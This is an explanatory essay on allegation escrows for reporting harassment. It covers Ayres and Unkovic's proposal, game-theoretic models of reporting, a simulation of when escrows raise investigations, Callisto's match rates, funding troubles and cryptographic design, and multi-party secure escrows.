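# Information escrows and their use for whistleblowing at AI companies

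## Why people hesitate to report first, and what Ayres and Unkovic proposed

In an information escrow, a third party called the escrow agent holds information and passes it on only under conditions fixed in advance. In an allegation escrow, the information is an accusation, and the agent releases it only once enough people have accused the same person or organization. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed allegation escrows chiefly for sexual harassment at universities. The nonprofit Callisto later built one for survivors of sexual assault, and another nonprofit, Psst, has offered an escrow to employees of AI and other technology companies.

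Suppose a professor gives a student a hug that goes on too long, and a year later does the same to a second student. Neither student knows about the other. Each would complain if someone else already had, but neither will go first, so the university receives no complaints.

The first person to accuse someone has a first-mover disadvantage because she may turn out to be the only accuser. In public scandals, others often come forward only after someone else has. After police arrested the Pennsylvania State University football coach Jerry Sandusky on child molestation charges in November 2011, ten more people came forward with similar accounts. In a survey of American students that Ayres and Unkovic cite, only 7% of those who had experienced harassment had reported it to a school employee, and 35% had told nobody.

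### Why nobody wants to go first

A lone accuser is easy to discredit. Harassment mostly happens in private, so a single complaint sets one person's word against another's, and the accused can say that the accuser is lying or has imagined it. Some harassers pick victims who already doubt that anyone would believe them. Even without retaliation, a failed complaint can damage the accuser's reputation. A second complaint helps a good deal, since it is harder to argue that two unconnected people are both disgruntled. But Ayres and Unkovic accept that the first accuser can still fare worst even when others follow.

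The other reason they give is that the student may not be sure anything wrong happened. She may wonder whether the professor's hug was a clumsy kindness. The answer might depend on what the professor intended, or on whether most students would have minded, and she can't easily tell on her own. Learning that others objected to the same behavior would settle the question. There is much less doubt when a professor demands sex in return for a grade, though even some victims of rape by an acquaintance say they were unsure how to classify what happened.

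Ayres and Unkovic compare the accusers' position to the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters who can't communicate each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the other has gone after a hare does better to do the same, so they can both end up with hares. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by betraying the other; each wants to make the same choice as the other. In this comparison, hunting the stag represents filing a complaint together, and hunting a hare represents staying silent.

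The hunter at least knows there is another hunter, but the student making the accusation doesn't know who the professor's other victims are, or whether he has any.

Cheng and Hsiaw (2020) later formalized this in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*. In their model, an employee who has had an experience of severity x gains ωx from reporting it and loses a fixed amount c. If the authority does not punish the manager, she loses a further βx to retaliation. The chance of punishment is γr, where r is the share of her colleagues who report, so every extra report makes the others safer. If she could count on all of them to report, she would report anything worse than c/(ω − β(1 − γ)). But in equilibrium, an employee on the borderline between reporting and staying silent does not know how many others will report. She treats every share from none to all as equally likely, so she expects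 half to report, and she reports only experiences worse than c/(ω − β(1 − γ/2)).

For example, with made-up values of ω = 1, β = 0.8, γ = 1 and c = 0.3, the bar for reporting rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If everyone's experience of the manager is close to 0.4, almost nobody reports, even though all of them would gain if everyone did. They may even know that their colleagues have had nearly the same experience. Cheng and Hsiaw call this an "open secret" equilibrium.

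All of this assumes that people are willing to report second. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models a hospital with a systemic problem, where they often aren't. Colleagues who back up a report have to give evidence, which draws attention to their own conduct, so staff who privately believe the whistleblower keep quiet. The argument is theoretical and not based on measurement, but it suggests that an escrow can't protect people from the investigation that follows a report, even if it spares them from accusing alone.

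### What the escrow does

With an escrow, the first of the two students could log on to a website in March, show that she has a valid university email address, and answer the sort of questions that a lawyer or a rape counselor would ask at a first interview. She could also attach photographs or a sworn video statement. Her submission is called a deposit, and she is a depositor. The escrow agent stores the deposit and tells neither the university nor the professor that it exists.

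The agent checks whether each new deposit accuses the same person as an earlier one. In October the second student deposits her own account, naming the same professor, so the two deposits match. If the trigger, the number of matching deposits needed for release, is two, the agent forwards both accounts together as formal complaints to an authority named in advance. If the second student had never made a deposit, the first account would have stayed with the agent. Ayres and Unkovic call such a deposit orphaned.

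When the first student deposited her complaint in March, she could not tell whether another was already waiting, in which case hers would trigger the release that day. She did know that nobody in authority would see her account unless it arrived with at least one other. The professor learns of both complaints together in October. Although the students made their deposits seven months apart, to anyone outside the escrow they reported at the same time, and neither has had to be the only known accuser.

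Simultaneity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the hunters in the stag hunt and the employees in Cheng and Hsiaw's model also choose at the same time and still fail to cooperate. An escrow adds a condition on release, so a student who deposits a report and finds no partner has lost some time and privacy but has not exposed herself to the professor.

The secrecy also makes the accusations more believable. Once a complaint is public, anyone who comes forward later may be copying its details or reinterpreting an old memory in its light. If two depositors separately describe the same lingering hug, neither can have got that detail from the other unless they colluded. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) presents a contrary model, in which the accusers' wish to act together makes their reports less credible.

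### Older kinds of escrow

Much of this existed already. Ayres and Unkovic sort information escrows into four classes, three of which were in use when they wrote:

- Commitment escrows hold something that the depositor hopes will never come out. A Denver addiction clinic had patients write letters confessing their drug use, and would send a patient's letter off if the patient tested positive for cocaine. A doctor's letter might go to the state medical board.
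- Posthumous escrows delay a disclosure that the depositor does want, as when a Supreme Court justice leaves papers to an archive that will open them only after certain people have died.
- Shared-interest escrows reveal an interest only if the other side has it too. In 2004, 773 people at Yale entered the names of 5,143 "crushes" before a graduation dance, and the system found 856 matching couples.
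- Allegation escrows were the untested class. The example is the one above, of students accusing the same professor.

The new part of Ayres and Unkovic's proposal was matching accusations. A 1998 patent application by John Ogilvie had already described an "information escrow" for potential whistleblowers, but its conditions for release did not include a deposit by a second person.

Dating and adoption registries are only a partial guide to how well an allegation escrow would work. Someone with a crush fears the reaction of the person who might match with them. An accuser fears the accused, who has deposited nothing, and has no reason to fear the other depositors. Unlike someone with a crush, she also can't name the person she hopes to match with.

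Nebraska's experience is less encouraging than Yale's. From 2001 the state required that parties to civil suits over money have the option of a settlement escrow, in which each side could deposit a confidential offer. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and the escrow settled one case. The state ended the program in 2004 and repealed the law in 2009. Ayres and Unkovic report this in a footnote, while their main text describes the record of shared-interest escrows in settling disputes, in dating and in adoption as a "dramatic success". Cybersettle, a company that applied a similar mechanism to more than 250,000 cases, is a strong example in their favor. Still, most offers in Nebraska apparently went unanswered, even though each litigant knew who the other party was and that the dispute was real. An accuser may not know who the other accusers are, or whether there are any.

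### The design and its costs

Ayres and Unkovic were developing their own nonprofit website alongside the article, so they had to settle details that a purely theoretical proposal could leave open. They are tentative about several of these choices.

Ayres and Unkovic favor a trigger of two. With a higher number, more people would accuse alongside each accuser, which might attract people otherwise too nervous to deposit a report. But many more reports would never reach the trigger, and in their simulation this second effect was much larger. For similar reasons, they rejected letting each depositor choose a trigger.

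Once there is a match, the escrow automatically forwards the deposits to the authority. Introducing the depositors to one another and letting them decide together what to do might well have attracted more people, but it would also have attracted people who file a false report just to find out who else has complained. With automatic forwarding, each depositor gives up the freedom to back out after a match, and in exchange knows that the others can't back out either. Ayres (2018) kept this feature in a later and more forceful proposal, *Targeting Repeat Offender NDAs*. Under that proposal, a court would enforce a nondisclosure agreement about sexual misconduct only if the accuser's allegations were in an escrow that would release them to the federal employment regulator as soon as another complaint named the same person.

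A depositor can turn her deposit into a direct report, made openly to the authority, at any time before a match. Writing the account down may make her more willing to report directly, and the agent can warn her when the legal deadline for a claim is near. Ayres and Unkovic name no particular drawback here, though they acknowledge that neither theory nor data settles the matter.

They are much less sure about the opposite right, to withdraw a report. They slightly favor forbidding withdrawal for the first year or two. A depositor whose report isn't released right away can infer that nobody deposited before her, so the first-mover disadvantage returns in a milder form. If withdrawal were allowed, some people would then pull out, and their reports could never match anyone's. Others would deposit for a day just to see whether a release followed. But people may hesitate to make a deposit they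 can't take back, and Ayres and Unkovic concede that forbidding withdrawal could lose more reports than it saves.

The professor hears nothing until there is a match. An anonymous warning might make him stop, but he could often guess who had complained, most likely the student he had harassed most recently. The secrecy is hard on an innocent person, who years later may have only a faded memory to set against several detailed accounts written close to the events. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own account of an awkward encounter when it happens. They admit that this doesn't help someone whose accuser invented the encounter, since he would have had no reason to write anything down.

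Financial escrow agents have almost no discretion, and an allegation escrow could work the same way, with software comparing the names of the accused without examining the rest of each deposit. Ayres and Unkovic would instead let the agent read deposits and refuse to forward any that seem to be made in bad faith or to have too little substance. This protects the accused, and it protects honest depositors from having their allegations released because of a match with a fake one. It also means that a match no longer guarantees release, so the contract should tell depositors that only a direct report is certain to reach its intended recipient.

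Finally, the agent should be legally separate from the university or employer and owe contractual duties only to the depositors. One reason is that employment law gives nearly all employees some right to see the documents their employer uses in decisions about them, so the employer must have no claim to the deposits. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, also required universities to act on harassment they reasonably should have known about, and a school might fear that this covered every deposit. Separation also stops an institution from searching the deposits for other information, such as who is cheating in exams or stealing from the company.

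An independent escrow keeps reports from the employer, which depositors would want but employers may dislike. An American employer can often defend itself against a harassment suit by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee failed to use its complaint procedure. It therefore wants to hear about problems early. A court might even take a large number of unmatched reports as a sign of the employer's indifference. Ayres and Unkovic think employers may be too comfortable with the existing rules to risk a change.

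### When are two reports about the same thing?

An escrow that requires two deposits naming the same person can miss problems that involve a whole group. If seven depositors accuse seven different members of a mathematics department, no one is named twice, so there is no match, even though something is plainly wrong with the department. Ayres and Unkovic considered adding a second trigger for groups but tentatively decided against it, because it would complicate both the matching and what depositors need to be told. It is also unclear how the same threshold could suit both a large history department and a tiny classics department.

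Two reports may also name the same person but be too different to count as a match. Suppose one student reports that a professor demanded sex and threatened her grade, and another reports that he tells offensive jokes in lectures. Both complaints are legitimate, but the second does little to corroborate the first. If the agent forwards them together, the first student is more or less alone, which is what she used the escrow to avoid. If the agent holds them back, neither may ever be forwarded, and a professor who may be coercing students carries on in the meantime. The screener has to guess what the first student would want, knowing that she would probably have stayed silent without the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic offer no rule for this. They write that the screener should decide which kind of mistake is worse and accept that some of the decisions will be regrettable.

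## When an escrow produces more reports, and when it produces fewer

Some of the people who use an escrow would otherwise have complained openly. If nobody else names the same professor, their deposits never reach the university, which loses those complaints. A professor who harasses only one student can only benefit from this, since there is no second victim to produce a match. Ayres and Unkovic therefore don't claim that escrows always increase reporting. They built a small simulation to find out when the reports gained from people who would have stayed silent make up for the ones lost.

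### A model with up to four victims

In the first stage of the model, a professor harasses up to four students over a period as long as five years. In the second stage, each victim decides, without knowing about the others, whether to make a direct report. If anyone does, the university investigates, and in the third stage victims who kept quiet may come forward. With an escrow, victims can instead make a deposit in the second stage, and the university also investigates if the number of deposits reaches the trigger.

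The model needs these parameters:

- F(x) is the chance that a professor harasses x students. It is 1% for one student, 3% for two, 3% for three and 6% for four, so 13% of professors harass somebody.
- p_d is the chance that a victim makes a direct report when there is no escrow (10%).
- p_f is the chance that a silent victim follows once she learns of a complaint (20%).
- T is the trigger (two deposits).
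- α_d is the share of would-be direct reporters who use the escrow instead (5%).
- α_s is the share of would-be silent victims who use the escrow (15%).

Ayres and Unkovic got these values by informally asking professors and students and using the typical answer. Surveys partly support the 10% figure. The two α values are guesses about how people would use a service that did not exist yet.

If a professor has two victims and each stays silent with probability 0.9 when there is no escrow, the chance that at least one reports him is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With an escrow, the chance that a given victim reports directly falls to 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the chance that she makes a deposit is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.14. The university investigates if at least one victim reports directly, which has probability 1 − 0.905² = 18.1%, or if both make deposits, which has probability 0.14² = 2.0%. The total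 chance of an investigation is therefore 20.1%. Diverted direct reports lower it by 0.9 percentage points, and matches raise it by 2.0.

For n victims, let e be the chance that a victim makes a deposit and s the chance that she does nothing, here 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. With a trigger of two, the university fails to investigate only if all the victims do nothing, or if one makes a deposit and the rest do nothing. The chance of an investigation is therefore:

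1 − sⁿ − n·e·sⁿ⁻¹

| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance of investigation with escrow | Deposits orphaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 63.6% |
| Average harasser | 27.3% | 31.2% | 74.0% |

The gain grows quickly with the number of victims, because two victims make one possible pair and four make six. Investigators also have more complaints per case, an average of 1.71 with the escrow and 1.58 without it, counting victims who come forward later. Many universities keep the name of the accused confidential, which makes it hard for other victims to come forward after a first complaint. With the name confidential, the averages are 1.35 with the escrow and 1.13 without it.

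Even in this favorable example, most deposits are never forwarded. The 74% figure is an average over harassers, and the figure per deposit is about 70% because professors with more victims are named in more deposits. Some professors named in unforwarded deposits are still investigated because another victim has reported them directly.

Raising the trigger to three leaves 97.1% of deposits without enough matches to be released, and investigations end up 2.7% below their level with no escrow. Ayres and Unkovic estimate that an escrow with a trigger of three would have to attract about 36% of silent victims, instead of 15%, to make up the difference.

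### How much depends on the guesses

An escrow does little good where most victims already report directly. If 70% would do so, adding an escrow lowers the average chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%. Few silent victims are left for it to attract, and each direct reporter who switches to it probably lowers the chance of an investigation.

Ayres and Unkovic also ran 81 combinations in which p_d and α_d each varied from 5% to 45%. After rounding to whole percentages, only 21 show a gain. When 10% of victims would report directly, the gain disappears between an α_d of 25% and 30%. When 20% would, it disappears between 10% and 15%. At a p_d of 5%, though, the escrow increases investigations by 11% to 37% at every α_d tested. Actual reporting may be closer to this last case, since one study they cite found that 4% of college rape victims had told a college official.

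The escrow also has to attract enough people who would otherwise say nothing. With the other values unchanged, the formula puts the break-even point at about 7% of these silent victims using the escrow. That share probably depends on how many others use it, because making a deposit is upsetting, takes effort, and seems pointless if nobody else is doing it. An unpopular escrow could therefore stay unpopular. For this reason, Ayres and Unkovic wanted to start at individual universities, where a depositor could assume that other victims of the same professor had at least heard of the escrow.

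Their assumptions about repeat offenders seem generous to the escrow. Only one in thirteen of the model's harassers has a single victim, and the average is about three. They cite a study of 92 labor arbitration decisions that found an average of 2.3 among harassers whose cases had reached arbitration. But the escrow lowers a one-time harasser's risk of investigation by only half a percentage point, so by the same formula roughly nine in ten harassers would have to be one-time offenders to cancel the gain from repeat offenders. This result would change if many more people who now report directly switched to the escrow.

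The value of p_f makes no difference to the chance of an investigation, since followers appear only after one has begun.

The model treats every act of harassment as equally serious. Ayres and Unkovic expect victims of blatant harassment to keep reporting directly, while doubtful cases wait in the escrow for corroboration. If so, some of the orphaned reports would be no great loss. This may be too hopeful, since a student whose professor has threatened her grade has more to fear from reporting him directly than one who is unsure whether a hug was harassment.

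### False reports and old accusations

The simulation includes no false accusers, but an escrow could attract them as it attracts honest ones, because nobody has to accuse alone. Some might also probe by filing a false deposit to learn whether genuine ones exist. Automatic forwarding is meant to discourage both, because a liar whose deposit matches another becomes a party to a formal complaint. A false deposit against an innocent professor does him no harm unless someone else also names him, whereas a false direct report would reach the university at once.

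Collusion is harder to deal with, since a trigger of two requires only two people willing to lie. Ayres and Unkovic accept that investigators may find collusion harder to detect in escrowed reports than in open ones. They suggest checking whether the depositors could have known each other. If the two attended the university in different years and live in different cities, collusion is less likely. Copycat reports are a smaller problem, at least until the escrow releases the reports, because deposits are secret.

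The number of innocent people an escrow would harm depends on how often people lie, and Ayres and Unkovic concede that this is hard to know even after an escrow has been running. They think the case for an escrow is stronger if false claims are rare and unreported harassment is common.

A professor who learns of an accusation years later will remember less about the day in question, and he may no longer be able to show where he was. He can still question the accuser, but she may have forgotten things that would have helped him. Legal time limits on claims exist partly to prevent these problems.

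The proposed escrow for potential defendants has problems too. Investigators might take a deposit as a sign of a guilty conscience, which would discourage innocent people from making one. A guilty professor could use the escrow to plant a false story that the student had made advances to him. Ayres and Unkovic reply that such a story becomes hard to believe once several students have independently accused him. Their reply addresses the worry about guilty professors but doesn't help an innocent one whose accusers have colluded.

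### Are two escrowed reports as convincing as two open ones?

Ayres and Unkovic expect matched deposits to be especially credible, because neither depositor could have copied the other. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a guilty person may harm one victim in each of two periods, and an innocent person may face one potential false accuser, or libeler, in each. Victims and libelers gain equally from an arrest and face the same costs of reporting. They differ only in the probability they assign to there being another accuser, which is p for a victim and q for a libeler. Because offenders tend to repeat, p is greater than q.

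Suppose the authority acts only when there are two allegations. If reports are public, whoever goes first risks that no one will follow, and victims have more reason than libelers to take that risk. In an example Lee and Suen give, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, 22% of victims who have seen no earlier report come forward immediately, compared with 8% of libelers. Going first is therefore some evidence of honesty, and the authority should give less weight to a delayed report that follows someone else's. This part of the model supports the worry about copycats.

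With an escrow, nobody has to risk being the only accuser. Lee and Suen assume that depositing an allegation has almost no downside until it is matched, so every victim and every libeler deposits one immediately. This produces more reports, but the authority can no longer learn anything from who was willing to go first. Lee said in the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020), "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect", meaning the extra reason to report when you know others may follow. Lee adds that sealing also removes the reason to wait.

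The difference can be large. Suppose that, in the example, the authority starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and that a guilty person is as likely to have a victim as an innocent person is to have a libeler. By Lee and Suen's formulas, two prompt public reports should make the authority about 89% sure of guilt, and two escrowed reports only 75%. If the authority needs to be 80% sure to act, it will never act on a match. Victims who understand this won't make deposits, so the escrow produces fewer reports than the open system did. If 75% is enough, the escrow does better than open reporting, and the authority acts against every offender who has two victims.

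The effect may be weaker in practice. The reports in the model have no content, so the authority can only count them and note when they arrived. It can't give extra weight to the fact that two strangers described the same unusual behavior, which was a large part of Ayres and Unkovic's argument. Lee and Suen also deliberately make reporting as burdensome for libelers as for victims, to test whether allegations can be credible even when both groups face the same burden. They note that if libelers hesitate to report because they fear exposure, the allegations that are made become more believable. An escrow that verifies identities and sends every match to investigators would give libelers some reason to fear exposure.

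Cheng and Hsiaw added a similar arrangement, which they call a holding tank, to the 2022 published version of their paper. According to the Brandeis International Business School, an ombudsman receives the reports and keeps them secret. Cheng and Hsiaw find that a holding tank can encourage reporting. It can also discourage reporting by raising the bar for access to the reports, since a report that would have had some effect by itself may have none until others join it.

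Secrecy can also discourage reporting in their model. As the Rotman School of Management summarizes it, people report more readily when they know that others have, and an escrow hides this from them. As a partial remedy, Ayres and Unkovic would publish the total number of deposits at regular intervals for large institutions, but not for small departments, where an increase of one could reveal who made the deposit.

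### What happens to people who still report alone

Once an escrow exists, a university might wonder why no one else has reported the person a lone accuser names. Ayres and Unkovic worry that this could lead to a "two-bite rule", under which a harasser is safe until a second person accuses him. But they argue that a lone accuser may have other support, such as emails or a witness, and that authorities already treat unsupported complaints with suspicion, so an escrow can't make them much more suspicious.

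In the two-victim case of the paper's own simulation, direct reports account for 18.1 of the 20.1 percentage points. The escrow's net gain is only about one point, which suggests that it would disappear if the university turned away one in ten of the people who complained alone.

Offenders may also adapt. In one of Lee and Suen's extensions, the guilty person knows that a single report can't get him arrested, so he always commits a first offense. If his first victim reports him publicly, he stops there. An escrow would hide her report from him, so he might go on to harm someone else, or he might stop in case she had made a deposit. Lee and Suen don't extend their analysis of escrows to offenders who plan ahead this way.

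*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, by Pei and Strulovici, centers on this kind of planning. In an early version that Lee and Suen summarize, an offender limits the number of people he abuses to avoid multiple accusations. A real victim then has less reason than a libeler to expect that another victim exists, which reverses the assumption behind Lee and Suen's main result. As the punishment becomes more severe, an accusation becomes almost useless as evidence of guilt. If harassers behave like this, an escrow with a trigger of two might reduce the number of people they harm, but it would have the most trouble catching those who stopped at one victim.

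## Callisto and the problem of trusting the escrow agent

Callisto, which Jess Ladd had founded in 2011 as a sexual health nonprofit, began running an allegation escrow on American campuses in 2015.

Colleges provided the first version, Callisto Campus, to their students. A student could write a time-stamped record of an assault and keep it to herself, send it directly to the college, or deposit it in a matching escrow. If another student named the same person, the college received both records and contacted both students. This was close to Ayres and Unkovic's proposal, with a trigger of two records and automatic forwarding. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 162,000 students had access that year, at twelve colleges and a theater.

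### How many deposits matched

From 2015 to 2018, 10% of the records in the matching escrow matched another one. In the 2017–18 school year, the share was 15%. Callisto published these percentages without the number of records behind them. The New York Health Foundation, which funded a pilot in that state, reports that in 2018–19 the site had 3,528 visitors and 280 new records, of which 87 "were submitted into a match". This probably means 87 deposits in the escrow rather than 87 matches, because 87 is 31% of the new records, close to the 30.1% of completed records that had gone into the escrow a year earlier. If 15% of the 87 found a match, that would be about 13 records, or roughly six pairs.

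In Ayres and Unkovic's main example, about 30% of deposits find a match. Callisto's lower share doesn't refute their model, which allows up to five years for a professor's victims to come forward, because most of these colleges had used Callisto for less time. Awareness was also uneven, and two victims of the same person can't match if one has never heard of the escrow. At one college, only 1.5% of undergraduates visited the site in 2017–18, while at another 35% did.

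A match means two people named the same person. Callisto's figures don't cover what the colleges did after a match, so they don't show how many matches led to an investigation.

### Whether the site led people to report

Callisto's best-known result is that survivors who visited the site were six times as likely to report their assault to the college or the police as survivors who did not. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier figure of five times and a fall in the average delay before reporting from 11 months to 4. The paper calls this "a very strong case for the usefulness of allegation escrows".

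The case is much weaker than that, because students chose whether to visit the site, and those already thinking about reporting had more reason to. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a college has 1,000 survivors, of whom 100 have decided to report and 900 never will. Forty of the 100 visit the site, and so do 60 of the 900. Then 40% of visitors report, compared with 6.7% of other survivors, a sixfold difference even though the site hasn't changed anyone's mind.

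Many of Callisto's visitors do seem to have been people of the first kind. In the 2018–19 survey that the New York Health Foundation describes, 43.6% of respondents had used the site's information about reporting options, and 36.3% had looked for school policies. The shorter delay has the same problem, since people who seek out a reporting tool might have reported sooner anyway.

A fairer test would count all the reports a college receives, including those from students who never visit the site, and compare colleges that have Callisto with similar ones that don't yet. No such study appears to exist. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an entry in an outside directory of campus programs, rates the evidence for Callisto's later version as "Emerging". Callisto's *Our Impact* reports that 75% of users said their emotional well-being improved after using the platform, again with no comparison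 group.

The economist Jennifer Doleac, who usually presses for rigorous evaluation of crime policy, has followed Callisto for years and recommends it because of its mechanism. In *A Terrible Human Problem*, Doleac (2026) argues that independent reports make each other more credible and that victims may report more readily if they can help stop a repeat offender. These arguments are good reasons to run a trial. Ladd has since left Callisto and co-founded a fund for start-ups working against sexual assault. Doleac notes in the newsletter Probable Causation that the fund expects each start-up to carry out a rigorous impact evaluation.

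### From the college to a counselor

Colleges were difficult customers for Callisto. Delays over contracts with Cornell and two other institutions forced it to find different partners for its New York pilot. Some administrators thought matching would be of limited use because perpetrators might come from outside the college. Doleac says that universities did not want to pay for bad news about how many of their students were being harmed, and that their lawyers pointed out they were less liable if they didn't know.

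Callisto ended its formal partnerships with colleges in 2019 and began to serve survivors directly, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. By mid-2022 its new tools, later named Callisto Vault, were open to more than half a million students on 38 campuses. From fall 2023, anyone with an email address from an American college could use them.

To make a deposit in Callisto Vault, a survivor entered the state where the incident happened, her contact details, and an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number, an email address or a social media account. After a match, a lawyer called a Legal Options Counselor reviewed the deposits and contacted each survivor separately. The counselor explained her options and could put the survivors in touch with one another. Callisto sent nothing to the college or the police, so a survivor who wanted to make a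 complaint had to do it herself.

Ayres and Unkovic had decided against an arrangement like this because depositors can back out after a match, and someone can make a false deposit to probe for other deposits without having to repeat the lie to an authority. In Callisto's later design, the counselor's review is the main protection against probing, and a survivor whose match backs out at least knows she is not the only victim.

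In return, survivors keep control of what happens to them, and those who only want to know whether they were the only one can find out without starting an investigation. But a match in Callisto Vault is less useful to investigators, because it may produce two complaints, one or none.

The match rates for the later version are hard to reconcile. Callisto reports a rate of 15% of the deposits made during a two-year pilot, but doesn't give the pilot's dates. Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto*, an undated page, gives a rate of about 1 in 40 (2.5%) among survivors who opted into matching. The firm cites no source, so this figure can't be treated as Callisto's own result. If it is right, opening the escrow to the whole country might explain much of the drop, because doing so adds many survivors on campuses where hardly anyone else has heard of it. Ayres and Unkovic wanted to start at individual universities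 for this reason. But a national escrow can match reports about someone who moves around, and Callisto did find matches between survivors on opposite coasts.

### An escrow that runs out of money

Callisto (2024) announced on September 25 that it would probably have to close unless it raised $1 million, and it stopped accepting new accounts. Less than two months later, its board voted unanimously to continue, and Callisto reopened the matching system. On October 28, 2026, Ryan (2026), a board member, wrote in *On Cornell, the culture of impunity, a solution that worked* that the board had begun winding Callisto down a few months earlier and that the portal, which had been open to 21 million people, had already shut. Ryan expected Callisto to disappear altogether unless it received a lot of money within a month.

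Closing is especially harmful for an escrow because years may pass before anyone makes a matching deposit. In 2024, Callisto said that if it dissolved, it would have to delete its data after giving survivors time to download their written accounts. A survivor could still use her downloaded account as evidence, but it could no longer be matched with anyone else's. Depositors therefore have to trust the escrow agent both to keep their secrets and to still exist when the next victim makes a deposit.

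### Keeping Callisto from reading the reports

If an escrow agent can read every deposit, the accused might hack it, bribe an employee or threaten its funding, and a court could order it to hand over its files. A depositor who trusts the agent still needs other victims to trust it, because without their deposits there is nothing to match. On Callisto Campus, the college's own officials held the key to the records that students released. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a design for the next version in which no Callisto employee could read a deposit at any stage.

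It works like this:

1. The survivor types her account into her browser, with an identifier for the perpetrator, say his phone number. The browser and a separate key server together turn the number into a long, random-looking code. The same phone number always gives the same code, but the key server learns neither.
2. From the code, the browser calculates a matching tag and two secret numbers, *a* and *k*. These two numbers define a straight line, y = ax + k.
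3. The browser calculates one point on that line. Its x-coordinate comes from the survivor's user ID, so each survivor has a different point.
4. The browser encrypts the account so that opening it requires both *k* and a counselor's private key. It encrypts the point for the counselor as well, and sends everything except *a* and *k* to Callisto's database with the tag.
5. The database server periodically looks for identical tags. When it finds two, it notifies Callisto's director of counseling, who can then see the survivors' states, the type of misconduct and the perpetrator's industry, but no names. The director assigns each survivor a counselor.
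6. The counselor decrypts the two points, draws the line through them, finds *k* and opens the accounts.

Suppose the phone number gives *a* = 3 and *k* = 5. A survivor whose x-coordinate is 2 deposits the point (2, 11). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so nobody can work out *k* from it alone. A second survivor, with an x-coordinate of 4, deposits (4, 17). Only one line passes through both points, and it crosses the y-axis at 5, which is *k*. If the first survivor deposits again about the same man, she produces the same point and reveals nothing new. The real system does this arithmetic with numbers of up to 78 digits.

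Callisto uses a key server because phone numbers are easy to guess. If anyone could turn a phone number into its tag, a thief with a copy of the database could try every number in the country and see who had been accused. The server's secret key prevents this, and Callisto split that key between two servers with different administrators so that breaking into one would not be enough.

Callisto uses outside lawyers as counselors because of the risk of subpoenas. If an employee could decrypt a deposit, a court could order Callisto to have it decrypted. The lawyers receive the accounts from people seeking legal advice, so Rajan and colleagues expect attorney-client privilege to protect what the lawyers read. This gives Callisto another reason to let survivors decide what happens after a match, because privilege would be harder to claim for an account that the lawyer had to pass straight to a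 university.

Rajan and colleagues' system still depends on the survivor's own computer being uncompromised and on each counselor protecting a passphrase. It also misses a match if two survivors give no identifier in common, for example if one enters a phone number and the other an Instagram account.

Requiring two points also protects a lone deposit less than it seems to. The browser calculates *k* from the identifier alone, so a dishonest counselor with a user account and a copy of the database could enter a man's phone number, obtain *k* and read a deposit about him even if it were the only one.

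Arun and colleagues point out two more problems. The key server identifies each user who logs in, so if a perpetrator gained access to it and saw that his victim had used Callisto the day after an assault, he could guess why. And someone who obtained a man's tag from the key server and broke into the database could count the accusations deposited against him without making one.

### Splitting the escrow among several organizations

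Arun and colleagues propose a Secure Allegation Escrow, which replaces the single escrow agent with a group of organizations that have different interests and may be in different countries. Each organization holds a share of every deposit. If fewer than half of them collude, they can learn nothing about who has accused whom.

Users register before they have anything to report. A user proves her identity to her employer, her university or some other certifying body, then receives a fixed number of single-use tokens from the organizations that run the escrow. To make a deposit, she connects through an anonymous network and spends a token, which proves that she is registered without revealing who she is. The organizations jointly calculate a tag for the accused and compare it with earlier tags. Once enough deposits match, a majority of the organizations combine their shares, which reveals the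 depositors' reports and real names to an authority chosen in advance.

Timing could still identify a depositor, for instance if she registered the week after an incident. Arun and colleagues suggest that employers register everyone when they join. In their design, the organizations also file dummy deposits at random times to hide the real ones.

An earlier system, WhoToo, also divides trust among several parties, but every deposit has the same trigger, and each new deposit takes more computation as the total grows. In a Secure Allegation Escrow, the computation per deposit stays constant. The tradeoff is that the organizations sometimes learn that two deposits match before either is due for release, though not who made them. Arun and colleagues proved their design secure under standard cryptographic assumptions and built a working prototype.

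Rajan and colleagues doubt that people would use a Secure Allegation Escrow, because they think people trust someone they can hold accountable, and a collective makes that difficult. Paying organizations to take part may also give the payer influence over them. They also object that the body handling registration would know who was likely to be using the escrow, although this matters less if an employer registers everybody. They thought a single nonprofit would be hard to coerce because its funding made it independent of anyone its users might accuse. That may have been true, but the same funding failed twice. If one member of a Secure Allegation Escrow closed, the remaining majority could in principle recover the deposits.

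### False deposits that look for real ones

Encryption can't stop someone from probing an escrow by filing an allegation just to see whether it matches another. The prober might be a journalist looking for a story, or a harasser who gets a friend to accuse him. Arun and colleagues accept that every allegation escrow is open to this. They defend against it by tying each deposit to a real identity, which the authority learns when the deposit is released. If the friend's deposit matches a genuine one, the friend has made a formal accusation under their own name and may have to answer for it.

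That only works if there is a real chance of release. A prober who could choose a trigger of 1,000 would never be exposed. Arun and colleagues therefore designed the matching so that a probe can reveal only deposits that would be released at the same time as the probe.

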